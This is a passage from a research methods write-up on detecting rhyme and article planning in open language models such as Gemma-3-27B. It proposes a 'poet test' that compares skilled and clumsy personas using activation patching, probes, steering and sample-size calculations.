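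*What's the plan?* reports evidence that helps to distinguish a plan from a lingering representation of the first line's sound. A feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words ending in "-ight" tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is still to come. It tends not to be active at the break after the second line, even though that line also ends in an "-ight" word. If the line break simply carried over the sound of the word before it, the feature should be active in both places. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at line breaks at all, which fits the finding that the model doesn't respond to steering there.

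Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when the researchers prevented all later tokens from attending to the last word of the first line, so the line break must have carried enough information by itself. The model also rhymed well when they blocked attention to the line break instead. Its rhyming got much worse only when they blocked both. This model therefore seems to have two routes to the rhyme, either of which is enough. A researcher who disables one route while the model simulates the bad rhymer and sees no change can't conclude that there was no plan.

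The remaining experiment holds the rhyme constant. The researchers calculated a vector for the difference between couplets ending in "night" and "light", then applied it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the sound of the first line can't favour either. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. This is the best sign that the line break in the larger model holds something more specific than a sound. But the experiment used only one test line and vectors based on a handful of prompts, and the vectors could have represented a topic, such as darkness, as well as the word.

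These results complicate the example of the poet who plans "night" and the bad rhymer who plans "dark". In the open models, researchers can reliably change the rhyme family but have much weaker control over the particular word. The poet test should therefore measure the rhyme family and the word separately. If the bad rhymer's line break contains no usable "-ight", the model may have no plan there, or it may have a plan for "dark" that a measure of rhyme can't detect.

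### Smaller plans

Some tasks, such as choosing "a" or "an" to suit the noun that follows, need a plan that reaches only one word ahead. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Claude answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests this with 458 descriptions of professions and objects, including the one for "accountant". The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. In these cases the researchers found features for the noun already active before the article. Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting random features didn't help. None of this had much effect when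 the right article was "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs a plan only to override it.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, by word association. They changed the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, so that only a direct influence could affect the output. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must normally pass through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". This looks more like a plan that the model acts on.

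*What's the plan?* finds the same kind of planning in all 23 of its models. The researchers used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered the model towards one of the nouns at a single token near the end of a question. Both the noun and the article shifted towards the target. The shift was far from complete when a question strongly suggested one answer, but steering worked well on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?" In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contributed little to this task, so a result about articles may not apply to verse.

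Agreement between a verb and a number works in a similar way. Given a prompt with 7 keys, 4 of them lost, Gemma-3-27B normally writes that there "are 3" left. Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. The steering must have carried information about the number as well as the verb, because the model never wrote "1" when the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering. This example worked unusually well, and on most questions steering rarely changed the number. Small Qwen models fail at this task by writing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They can work out the number, but they don't use it to choose the verb.

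Language models can also plan when writing code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. Its method could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had two plans at once, one for the right formula and one for a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the wrong plan, the model wrote the correct program. A poor result can therefore come from a bad plan that researchers can identify and remove. Here the weakness was in the predictor itself, which was not portraying a bad programmer.

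### Choosing a model, a position and a task

Gemma-3-27B is the best choice for the main experiment. It is open, it rhymes well, and two groups using different methods have found that its processing at the line break affects the rhyme. *What's the plan?* found this in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned version is easier to start with because instruction-tuned models generally rhyme more consistently. The base version is a useful check because it can continue a bad poet's writing without first playing an assistant imitating the poet.

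Gemma 2 9B would suit a pilot that uses less compute. Its planning site is also the line break, and *What's the plan?* has already traced part of its circuit. Two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information to later tokens. In four couplets, setting those heads to their activity under steering reproduced 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. Qwen3-32B would be a good comparison, because probes detect the rhyme at a position that has almost no effect on its output. If a probe gives similar results for the two speakers in both Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, it is probably not measuring a plan. Newer models may plan further ahead, but a researcher would first have to find their planning sites.

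The main site should be the line break in layers 30 to 40, starting with layer 33. Gemma-3-27B can also find the rhyme by attending to the last word of the first line, so the researcher should run each test twice, once normally and once with that attention blocked. The blocked run gives a cleaner measure of what the line break contributes, while the normal run shows whether that contribution matters when the model can use both routes.

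Before adding any persona, the researcher should check four things:

- The model rhymes in most of its second lines when nobody interferes.
- Patching a different rhyme into the line break changes the ending much more often than patching in zeros or activity from an unrelated sentence.
- The changed lines pass the regeneration test, so that the words before the ending lead towards the new rhyme.
- Patching between first lines that rhyme with each other can change which rhyming word the model writes. If it can't, the experiment can compare the speakers' rhyme families but not their planned words.

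The first three are requirements. The fourth determines only how detailed the comparison can be, and on current evidence Gemma-3-27B might pass it only partly.

The number of couplets also needs to grow. With five pairs of prompts, Ma and Rui measured their main result to within about 0.15 either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so getting it down to 0.05 would take about nine times as many:

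5 × (0.15 / 0.05)² = 45 pairs

This assumes that new pairs vary about as much as the old ones. Extra samples from the same five pairs would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between couplets. Using the same couplets for both speakers should also help, since a difficult couplet would then count against both.

Article agreement should come second, or first for a researcher with only a small model. The noun isn't in the prompt, so a probe can't read it there, although the description still hints at it. A single token, "a" or "an", shows whether the model prepared for the noun. The skilled speaker's answer should be the one that needs "an", because the evidence of planning is weak for "a". In an invented example, an expert might complete "Someone who studies insects is" with "an entomologist", while a speaker who doesn't know the term might write "a bug scientist".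 If patching in the second speaker's activity from just before the article makes the expert write "a bug scientist", the plan has transferred between speakers. If the expert writes "a entomologist" instead, the patch has transferred a preference for "a" without the planned noun.

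## Writing the personas and checking that they work

A persona prompt for the poet test should change how well the model rhymes without changing the rest of its writing. In practice, persona prompts often change the model's style but not its ability. For example, a model writing as a small child or a weak student may talk differently but still give the right answers. Before looking for a plan, a researcher needs evidence that the model rhymes less often as the clumsy poet than as the skilled one.

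### How well models simulate limited ability

Some early results were encouraging. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to simulate children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, the parent explains that Maxi put some chocolate in a cupboard and went out, and that his mother then moved it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look. Real three-year-olds often get this wrong, but from about the age of four most children realise that Maxi doesn't know about the move. The simulated children's answers generally became longer and more accurate with age. However, GPT-4 was often right on this task even when simulating a one-year-old. In one transcript, a simulated child gives the correct answer in baby talk ("Cup-cup! Choco!"), so the persona had changed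 the model's style but not its skill at the task.

Stronger models are often worse at simulating weaker students. According to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions generally rose with the level of student it was simulating. But *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's more capable o1 model scored 99.0 percent whatever its persona. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulated school classes at four skill levels and found that models with weaker maths often imitated struggling students better. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem a "competence paradox", in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject.

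In the largest of these tests, the personas had almost no effect on scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, gave 42 models 793 English reading questions and told them to answer as a test-taker of lower, medium or higher proficiency. Only eight models' scores rose in order from the lower persona to the higher one, and the average gap between those two personas was 0.56 percentage points. The researchers deliberately kept the persona descriptions short. Listing the mistakes to make in the prompt would have lowered the scores, but it would also have determined which errors the models made.

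Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, looked for finer gradations by giving each persona a level of cognitive reflection from 0 to 4, meaning how readily the persona questions a first answer. One question is how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. In four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks on both tests of this kind, whatever its assigned level. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made some of the tempting errors, but 49 to 85 percent of their personas still got full marks, compared with under 10 percent of 473 human adults. All four models matched their assigned personalities much more closely on questionnaires, where the persona only has to describe itself.

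An average can hide this kind of failure. On one of the two tests, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer exactly as often as people did, about a third of the time. But half its personas got all four questions right, and only 20 percent got two or three right, compared with 73 percent of people. Similarly, a clumsy poet could rhyme half the time because some couplets always rhyme and others never do, so a researcher should check the rate for each couplet as well as the average.

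Turning off written reasoning removed most of the tempting errors from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. This is a concern for the poet test, which measures a plan that forms while the model writes the couplet without written reasoning. Some models may be worst at simulating a weaker speaker under those conditions.

Prompts meant to raise ability also have modest effects. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, and each extra level of education in a persona raised accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. "A prize-winning poet" may therefore add little to a model that already rhymes well, so most of the difference between the speakers will have to come from the clumsy one.

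None of these experiments measured rhyme. Bad verse may be easier to simulate than a wrong exam answer, since the training text probably contains a lot of bad verse, but that needs testing.

### Ways to specify the speaker

The simplest persona prompt is a label, such as "a clumsy poet". It is easy to match with a contrasting prompt, "a skilled poet", because only one word changes. But the reading tests suggest that labels can be very weak. With a base model, a label also has to make sense as part of a document. Few real books describe their author as clumsy, so the phrase may suggest a parody. "First attempts from an evening class in poetry" is a more natural heading for bad verse.

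A long biography can narrow the possible speakers to roughly one person, whereas a short list of traits fits a great many, as Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. But a biography also brings in topics and moods that could affect the verse. A researcher shouldn't ask a chatbot to write the clumsy poet's biography. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites evidence that personas written by instruction-tuned models leave out difficulties and other unfavourable traits.

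Sample verses show the speaker's ability without describing it. Kang and colleagues found that short samples of a person's conversation made base models write more like that person. Milička and colleagues similarly started some conversations with about 100 turns of a real child's speech, without ever stating the child's age. They call this the most effective way to simulate a particular age group, but also single it out as a condition in which GPT-4 was too accurate.

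In the poet test, if none of the clumsy poet's sample couplets rhyme, the model may infer that the poet prefers unrhymed verse. Some should therefore rhyme, and the heading should say that the couplets are meant to rhyme. The samples must avoid the rhyme sounds of the test couplets, which the model could copy. Both speakers need the same number of samples, since a small model may rhyme only after it has seen a finished couplet.

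The last option is to steer the model along a persona direction, which leaves the text identical for both speakers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered personality in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* by changing the activity of neurons linked to traits such as extraversion. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the effects on two reasoning benchmarks were largest at 7 billion and close to noise at 14 billion. The researchers steered personality and not skill, but the trend is discouraging for a model the size of Gemma-3-27B.

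Steering can also damage the network. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personality settings lowered accuracy on one of those benchmarks, one of them by 39.5 percentage points. Half of the settings were the opposites of the other half, so some of that loss probably came from the disturbance itself. In the poet test, a damaged model would rhyme badly for reasons unrelated to the speaker. A researcher who steers should therefore do it before the first line of the couplet, well away from the planning site, and check that a random change of the same size doesn't also spoil the rhymes.

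The best choice depends on whether the model has had post-training. Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of speakers, using almost the same formula as the ideal predictor's. They argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, so the assistant's voice persists whoever is supposed to be talking. To test this, they compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on real conversations. The tuned models gave much lower probability to what people wrote than to their own output, while the base models gave the two about equal probability. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that this kind of gap is wider in newer models.

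Base models also sometimes drift off topic or stop following the speaker's aims, though a single couplet leaves little room for this. For the base version of Gemma-3-27B, sample verses under a natural heading are the best starting point. For the instruction-tuned version, a researcher could combine a label with samples and then supply the first few words of the second line, as Ma and Rui did, so that the assistant can't introduce the poem first.

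### Separating skill from style

Irrelevant details in a persona can change how well a model performs. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues added facts such as a name or a favourite colour to their prompts, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. If the skilled poet is called Isabelle and the clumsy one Victor, the names could account for part of any difference between them. The two prompts should therefore differ in as few words as possible.

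Style is harder to control because it tends to go along with skill. A prompt for a prize-winning poet is likely to produce grander language as well as better rhymes, so a plan could change because of the vocabulary. Pairing each style with each skill level separates their effects. The table gives four invented speakers, each with a label and one sample couplet. A full prompt would contain about six samples.

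| Speaker | Label | Sample couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, ornate | These couplets are by a skilled poet who likes grand, ornate language. | The amber dusk descends on mast and spar, / And gilds the tide beneath the evening star. |
| Clumsy, plain | These couplets are by a clumsy poet who likes plain, simple language. | The boats come in when it is getting late, / And some lights are already on near the water. |
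| Skilled, plain | These couplets are by a skilled poet who likes plain, simple language. | The boats come in before the end of day, / And lamps go on in houses by the bay. |
| Clumsy, ornate | These couplets are by a clumsy poet who likes grand, ornate language. | The amber dusk descends on spar and mast, / And gilds the shimmering tide with luminous glow. |

All four labels have twelve words. Every couplet describes a harbour at dusk in the same calm mood, and within each style the skilled and clumsy couplets have the same number of words. The clumsy ones fail to rhyme, and their second lines run two syllables too long. A researcher should still count the tokens, because a model may split "clumsy" into more pieces than "skilled", which would shift every later token.

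The word "clumsy" also sounds negative, which could darken the mood of the verse. Repeating the test with other pairs, such as "experienced" and "inexperienced", would show whether the result depends on one word. It would also help to test a version that doesn't mention rhyme. The sentence about someone who has never managed to rhyme is close to an instruction not to rhyme, so it may lead the model to plan a failure that a more general description of low skill would not.

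An invented example shows why two prompts aren't enough. Suppose the skilled ornate poet rhymes 90 percent of the time, the clumsy plain poet 30 percent, and the other two 60 percent each. A researcher who compared only the first two would find a gap of 60 points and attribute it all to skill. The full set gives:

Effect of skill = ½ × [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.30)] = 0.30

Effect of style = ½ × [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.30)] = 0.30

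The first line compares skilled with clumsy within each style, and the second compares ornate with plain at each skill level. Style accounted for half of the apparent skill effect.

The same four prompts can give a cleaner steering direction. A researcher would subtract the clumsy poet's average activity from the skilled poet's within each style, then average the two differences. This should largely cancel activity that reflects only whether the language is ornate or plain.

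### The manipulation check

A manipulation check tests whether the persona prompt changed what it was supposed to change, which here is the speaker's skill. The researcher has the model write second lines for a new set of first lines, without altering its internal activity, and scores the second lines in three ways.

The rhyme rate is the share of second lines whose last word rhymes with the last word of the first line. Rhymes can be checked by sound with a pronouncing dictionary, and repeating the same word doesn't count. Metre errors are missing or extra syllables and misplaced stresses. "She felt a sudden sense of fright" has eight syllables and "and went inside because it was so dark" has ten, so the second line has at least two errors. To measure quality, human raters choose the better of two second lines written for the same first line, one from each speaker.

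The raters shouldn't know which persona produced which line, or that a machine wrote them. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines how beliefs about who wrote a text bias the literary judgements of both people and AI models. Spelling and layout should also match across personas, since differences in either could reveal which lines came from the clumsy poet.

The researcher should set the thresholds before measuring any plans. Reasonable ones might be:

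- The skilled poet rhymes in at least 80 percent of second lines and the clumsy poet in no more than 30 percent.
- The clumsy poet makes at least twice as many metre errors.
- Raters prefer the skilled poet's line in at least 75 percent of pairs.
- Changing only the style moves the rhyme rate by less than 10 percentage points at either level of skill.
- At least 95 percent of the outputs are a single line of verse and nothing else.

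The first threshold matters most because the plan being tested is a plan to rhyme. The next two help show what kind of change occurred. If the rhymes disappear but the metre and quality stay the same, the model has probably treated the prompt as an instruction not to rhyme.

The gap in rhyme rates has to be large because a weak persona leaves some weight on a competent speaker. With the earlier example's rates of 95 percent for the good poet and 10 percent for the bad rhymer, a combined rate of 30 percent would put the weight on the good poet at:

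(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.24

So even a clumsy poet who just passes could be about a quarter skilled, which would blur any difference in the plans.

Generating lines is cheap, so the check can use 500 first lines even if the patching experiments use only 45. With one second line per speaker for each, the 95 percent margin of error on a gap between 80 and 30 percent is about 5 points:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 500) ≈ 0.05

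The researcher should then confirm that the gap also appears on the 45 couplets used for patching, and count how many different rhyme words each speaker uses. If both speakers nearly always choose "night", the couplets can't show whether they plan different words. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found, from about 1.1 million generated poems, that models' poems fall within a narrow range.

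Without this check, an unchanged plan means nothing. Suppose both speakers rhyme 85 percent of the time and the model represents "-ight" at the line break in both runs. The model has in effect written as the same poet twice, so every account of the plan predicts this result, and it can't show whether the model plans the same way for everyone. An unchanged plan is informative only when the clumsy poet's lines stop rhyming. If the plans differ but the rhyme rates don't, the persona prompt may have changed the topic or vocabulary rather than the skill.

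If a persona fails the check, the researcher can revise the prompt and try again on fresh couplets, because by Milička's rule of method, another prompt might still produce a clumsy poet. The researcher should base the revisions only on the finished lines. Otherwise, they might keep adjusting the prompt until the plans look different.

### How a persona fails

The easiest failures to spot are refusals and commentary. A chatbot might refuse to write badly, or announce that a couplet will be deliberately terrible before writing it. When Milička and colleagues had the model simulate an expert simulating a child, it sometimes added notes in brackets about the child's answer. In one note, it said that a two-year-old wouldn't understand what Maxi believes, though the simulated two-year-old had just given the right answer. The assistant was still controlling the output, and it described a less capable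 child than the one it had simulated.

Caricature is harder to recognise because the verse really is bad. Govindarajan and Biester (2025), in *Dark & Stormy*, had models write entries for a contest to find the worst opening sentence of a novel. The models copied the form but exaggerated it more than people did, even though people also write these entries badly on purpose. GPT-5's sentences averaged 9.2 very unexpected tokens, compared with 5.1 in people's entries, and included phrases such as "tragic omelet".

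The same thing happens with personality. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and a personality questionnaire. In the models that followed the assigned traits most closely, the high and low groups differed by more than six standard deviations, whereas groups of real people usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. Further training on role-play didn't help in the two cases they studied, and it narrowed the range of personas.

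A clumsy-poet persona might be a caricature that never rhymes, whereas real beginners sometimes do. Its failure to rhyme could look planned inside the network, and might be, but the finding would apply only to the caricature. Couplets written by real beginners for the same first lines would give a realistic rhyme rate for comparison.

Some personas fail because their writing only looks unskilled. The model might write "and hopd that dawn wuld end the nite" (an invented example), which has perfect rhyme and metre despite the misspellings. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between bugs inserted at random and errors that come from a student's flawed reasoning. Correcting the spelling before scoring exposes this kind of failure. If the corrected line passes as the skilled poet's, the persona has changed only the surface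 of the writing.

Finally, the speaker may start out clumsy and then revert to the assistant's level. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) had seven models play students who had just given a wrong answer because of a misconception. A faithful simulation should correct itself when the teacher addresses that misconception, but not when the teacher addresses a different one. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the right answer 91 percent of the time after relevant feedback and 89 percent after irrelevant feedback. When told only that the answer was wrong, it switched 73 percent of the time. The models were evidently solving the problem again with their own knowledge, although the task was made harder by prompts that gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it.

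A clumsy poet could revert in the same way after a few lines, or as soon as someone points out that a couplet doesn't rhyme. The main experiment should therefore use one couplet per run, with no feedback. A separate run of ten couplets would show how long the persona lasts. If the clumsy poet rhymes 20 percent of the time in the first couplet and 80 percent by the tenth, the plans in the later couplets belong to a different speaker.

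## The poet test, step by step

In the poet test, a language model plays a skilled poet and a clumsy one, continuing the same first lines in both roles. The test compares the plans the model forms before writing the second lines. The version below is for Gemma-3-27B, in which Ma and Rui could redirect the rhyme by patching the line break. It assumes both personas have passed the manipulation check. All test results given here are invented.

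### Preparing the prompts

The researcher needs pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word. One of Ma and Rui's pairs is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". A line break and the words "and hoped that" follow each first line, and the model has to continue from there.

The lines have to match this closely because a patch copies everything at the line break, including anything the model has stored there about the subject of the first line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, therefore used poems that were identical up to the word that sets the rhyme. He replaced the activity at the line break in every layer of Gemma 2 2B with activity from the matching poem. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. The activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so the small model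 had stored something there about the last word, but it made no detectable use of it for the rhyme.

Each speaker gets both first lines, so there are four prompts per pair: skilled "fright", skilled "fear", clumsy "fright" and clumsy "fear". The donor is the run that supplies the activity for a patch, and the receiving speaker is the one whose line the patch might change.

### Running the test

The main run has five steps:

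1. Process each prompt up to the line break and save the activity there at every layer.
2. Have the model write 50 second lines from each prompt, the number that *What's the plan?* used, and save the activity at each word. With 45 pairs this gives 45 × 4 × 50 = 9,000 lines.
3. Sort the lines by whether they rhyme with their first line.
4. Patch the line break between runs at layer 33, and have the model write 50 new lines for each patch.
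5. Remove the last word from both the original and the patched lines, and have the model fill it in again without seeing the first line.

The researcher should patch in both directions, from "fear" to "fright" and from "fright" to "fear", and average the two results for each pair. Step 4 also needs a second run in which the model can't attend to the last word of the first line.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make a model's output less random, because this changes the behaviour under study. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If the clumsy poet rhymes in 30 percent of lines at the normal setting, always picking the most likely token might produce a poet who never rhymes.

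### Lines that fail to rhyme

The lines that the clumsy poet fails to rhyme are the most important in the test, because they can show whether the model had a good plan and didn't use it. If the clumsy poet rhymes 30 percent of its lines, keeping only those would discard most of the evidence about clumsiness and leave the lines in which the model wrote most like the skilled poet. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a similar problem in its test of backward planning, which used only couplets that the model had rhymed. That selection inflated the model's accuracy at completing the original lines.

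Comparing the clumsy poet's successes and failures at the line break doesn't work within a single prompt, because the model's activity there is the same in all 50 runs.

A researcher can work around this in two ways. One is to choose couplets on which the clumsy poet almost always fails, say in at least 45 of 50 lines, and patch the activity at the clumsy poet's line breaks into the skilled poet's runs. If the skilled poet then produces the rhyme the donor couplet calls for, the patched activity contained usable information that the clumsy poet's own lines rarely reflected. The other is to compare successful and failed lines at later positions, after the model has sampled different words. This comparison would reveal a plan that is present at the line break but fades halfway through the failed lines.

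When models rhyme badly without being asked to, the cause may be a weak plan. *What's the plan?* found that its measures of planning correlated with successful rhyming, and suggests that the rhyming circuit can be only slightly involved when a model rhymes badly. If the clumsy poet rhymed badly while the model had a strong, usable plan, that would be a different kind of failure.

### Decoding the chosen word

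For the first measurement, the researcher trains a probe on the skilled poet's line breaks to predict the last word of the second line, then tests it on the clumsy poet's. This requires a separate, larger set of first lines. Ma and Rui trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. They also had the model take the most likely token at each step, so that each line break had one word to predict. The researcher can reasonably do the same here, as long as the lines for the other measurements come from normal sampling.

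The comparison is a probe trained on the clumsy poet's own line breaks. If it predicts the clumsy poet's words well and the probe trained on the skilled poet doesn't, the model may store the two speakers' endings differently. But differences in training vocabulary could also explain the gap. A probe can't predict "dark" for the clumsy poet if its training data has no examples of the skilled poet writing "dark", so the training set should include first lines ending in words like "bark" that can elicit this rhyme.

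When a couplet rhymes, the probe may be detecting only the sound of "fright", but couplets that fail to rhyme avoid this problem. If the clumsy poet ends the couplet with "dark" and the probe predicts "dark", the sound of the first line can't explain the prediction, although its meaning might. If the probe predicts "night" instead, patching is needed to test whether "night" is a plan the model can use.

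*Slot Machines* (2026) gives another example of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to use. Its prompts listed people and their traits, and its experiments suggested that a probe could read Alice's trait from the model's activity at the words about Bob. The researchers then patched in activity from a prompt in which Alice had a different trait. Patching at the words about Alice made the model report the new trait, but patching at the words about Bob had almost no effect.

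### Patching within and across speakers

Within-speaker patching copies the line break from the skilled "fear" run into the skilled "fright" run. The effect is the share of lines that end in a rhyme for "fear" after the patch, minus the share that do so without it. This shows how well a patch can work when the speaker stays the same.

In cross-persona patching, the researcher copies activity from the clumsy poet's "fear" run into the same skilled poet's "fright" run and calculates the effect in the same way. The researcher then repeats both kinds of patch, this time patching into the clumsy poet's runs.

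The scoring needs care because a patch can put the new word in the wrong place. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break, the model made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme family rose from 21 without steering to 38 with it, which suggested that steering had worked a little. When he excluded lines in which "around" appeared before the last word, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it.

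In the poet test, a line should count as changed only if its last word rhymes with the donor's first line, isn't the word that ends that line, and doesn't appear earlier in the second line. Supplying "and hoped that" also helps, because these words separate the patched position from the first word the model generates.

The score should depend on the words the model writes, not on small changes in their probabilities. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes this distinction in its patching tests. A patch that changes the probabilities without changing the most likely answer has affected the model, but this doesn't show that it has transferred a computation.

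### Regenerating the last word

In the last measurement, the researcher applies the regeneration test for backward planning to both speakers' second lines. The researcher also removes everything about the speaker from the prompt, because mentioning a skilled poet could encourage the model to look for a rhyme.

The patched lines show whether the model now tends to supply a rhyme for "fear". If it does after a within-speaker patch but not after a cross-persona patch, the other speaker's activity may have changed the last word without changing how the model prepares for it.

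The failed lines could give the clearest sign of an unused plan. Suppose the clumsy poet writes "and hoped that dawn would end the day" after a line ending in "fright". If the model usually writes "night" when the last word is removed, the line was probably leading to a rhyme that the clumsy poet didn't write. One such line could be a coincidence, since "night" suits the meaning, so the researcher should count them over all the couplets. Regenerating the same non-rhyming word is much weaker evidence of a plan. The model may well write "dark" again after "and went inside because it was so", but an improvised line also ends in a word that fits what came before.

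### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio compares the two kinds of patch:

Transfer ratio = cross-persona effect / within-speaker effect

Both effects must come from the same receiving speaker. The clumsy poet rarely ends a line with a rhyme, so even a perfect patch may change few of its lines. Dividing the cross-speaker effect by the within-speaker effect largely corrects for this.

Suppose that patching from the skilled "fear" run gives the skilled poet the new rhyme in 60 percent of lines, and that patching from the clumsy "fear" run does so in 54 percent (these numbers are invented, and both are net of the rate without a patch). The ratio is:

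0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90

The researcher should average each effect over all the pairs before dividing. Otherwise, a single pair with a within-speaker effect of 0.02 and a cross-persona effect of 0.10 would contribute a ratio of 5 and distort the average. If the average within-speaker effect is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless and the researcher should report the two effects separately.

The table compares this invented result with a contrasting one.

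| Invented result | Receiving speaker | Within-speaker effect | Cross-persona effect | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High transfer | Skilled poet | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| High transfer | Clumsy poet | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Low transfer | Skilled poet | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Low transfer | Clumsy poet | 0.05 | 0.40 | Not meaningful |

The high-transfer result supports late adjustment. Activity from the clumsy poet's line break helps the skilled poet rhyme almost as much as the skilled poet's own activity does, even though the clumsy poet seldom rhymes. The skilled poet's activity doesn't help the clumsy poet rhyme, which suggests that something after the line break prevents the rhyme.

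But if the patch carried only the sound of "fear", the clumsy poet may have had no plan. Regenerating the last word of the failed lines would help to distinguish a missing plan from late adjustment. If the lines lead towards the missing rhyme more than chance would predict, late adjustment is the better explanation. Otherwise, the poet may still have had no plan.

In the low-transfer result, the skilled poet's activity makes the clumsy poet rhyme in an extra 40 percent of lines. This counts against late adjustment, because a late block on rhymes should have prevented the increase. It also counts against separate planners, unless they store their plans in the same form. The result is still consistent with a shared planner, a missing plan or a planned failure.

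The researcher can narrow these down by looking at what the skilled poet wrote after receiving the clumsy poet's activity. Suppose the clumsy poet usually ends the "fear" couplet with "outside". If the skilled poet now writes "outside" too, the patch has transferred a plan for a non-rhyming word, as we would expect from a shared planner or a planned failure. If the skilled poet goes back to rhyming with "fright", or the endings follow no pattern, the clumsy poet probably had no plan to transfer.

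A slightly low ratio has a simpler possible explanation, which is that the patch also carries information about the speaker. The researcher can measure this by patching from the clumsy "fright" run into the skilled "fright" run, so that only the speaker differs. Suppose this reduces the skilled poet's rhyme rate from 90 to 81 percent. The patch has then made the skilled poet a little clumsier, and the same loss would be enough to explain the drop from 0.60 to 0.54:

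0.60 × (0.81 / 0.90) = 0.54

In this case the ratio of 0.90 would not be evidence that the two speakers' rhyme plans differ. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses a similar control, in which the two prompts have the same answer but require different computations.

### How many couplets the test needs

Ma and Rui's best success rate at the line break had a 95 percent interval of about 0.15 either side, based on five pairs of prompts. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, and the standard error is the spread between pairs (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Working backwards gives:

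Spread between pairs = 0.15 × √5 / 1.96 ≈ 0.17

The poet test mainly needs the difference between two effects, within and across speakers, measured on the same pairs. Miller gives a formula for such paired comparisons. If each effect has a spread of 0.17 and the correlation between them is 0.3, the spread of their differences is:

√(0.17² + 0.17² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.17²) ≈ 0.20

The correlation is a guess. With no correlation, the spread would be 0.24.

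The number of pairs also depends on how small a drop the researcher wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of size d, using the usual 5 percent significance level, the number is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.20 / d)²

Detecting a drop of 0.15, such as from 0.60 to 0.45, takes about 14 pairs, while a drop of 0.05 takes about 126. The drop in the worked example, from 0.60 to 0.54, would take about 88.

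The test could reliably detect a drop of about 0.08 or more with the 45 pairs suggested earlier for measuring a single success rate. If the two effects have the spreads and correlation assumed above, the interval around the ratio of 0.90 would extend about 0.09 on either side. So 45 pairs are enough to distinguish the high-transfer result from the low-transfer one, but not to show that two speakers' plans are exactly the same.

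These figures are approximate for several reasons:

- The formula assumes that the average difference roughly follows a normal distribution. Allowing for having to estimate the spread from the data adds about two pairs to each total.
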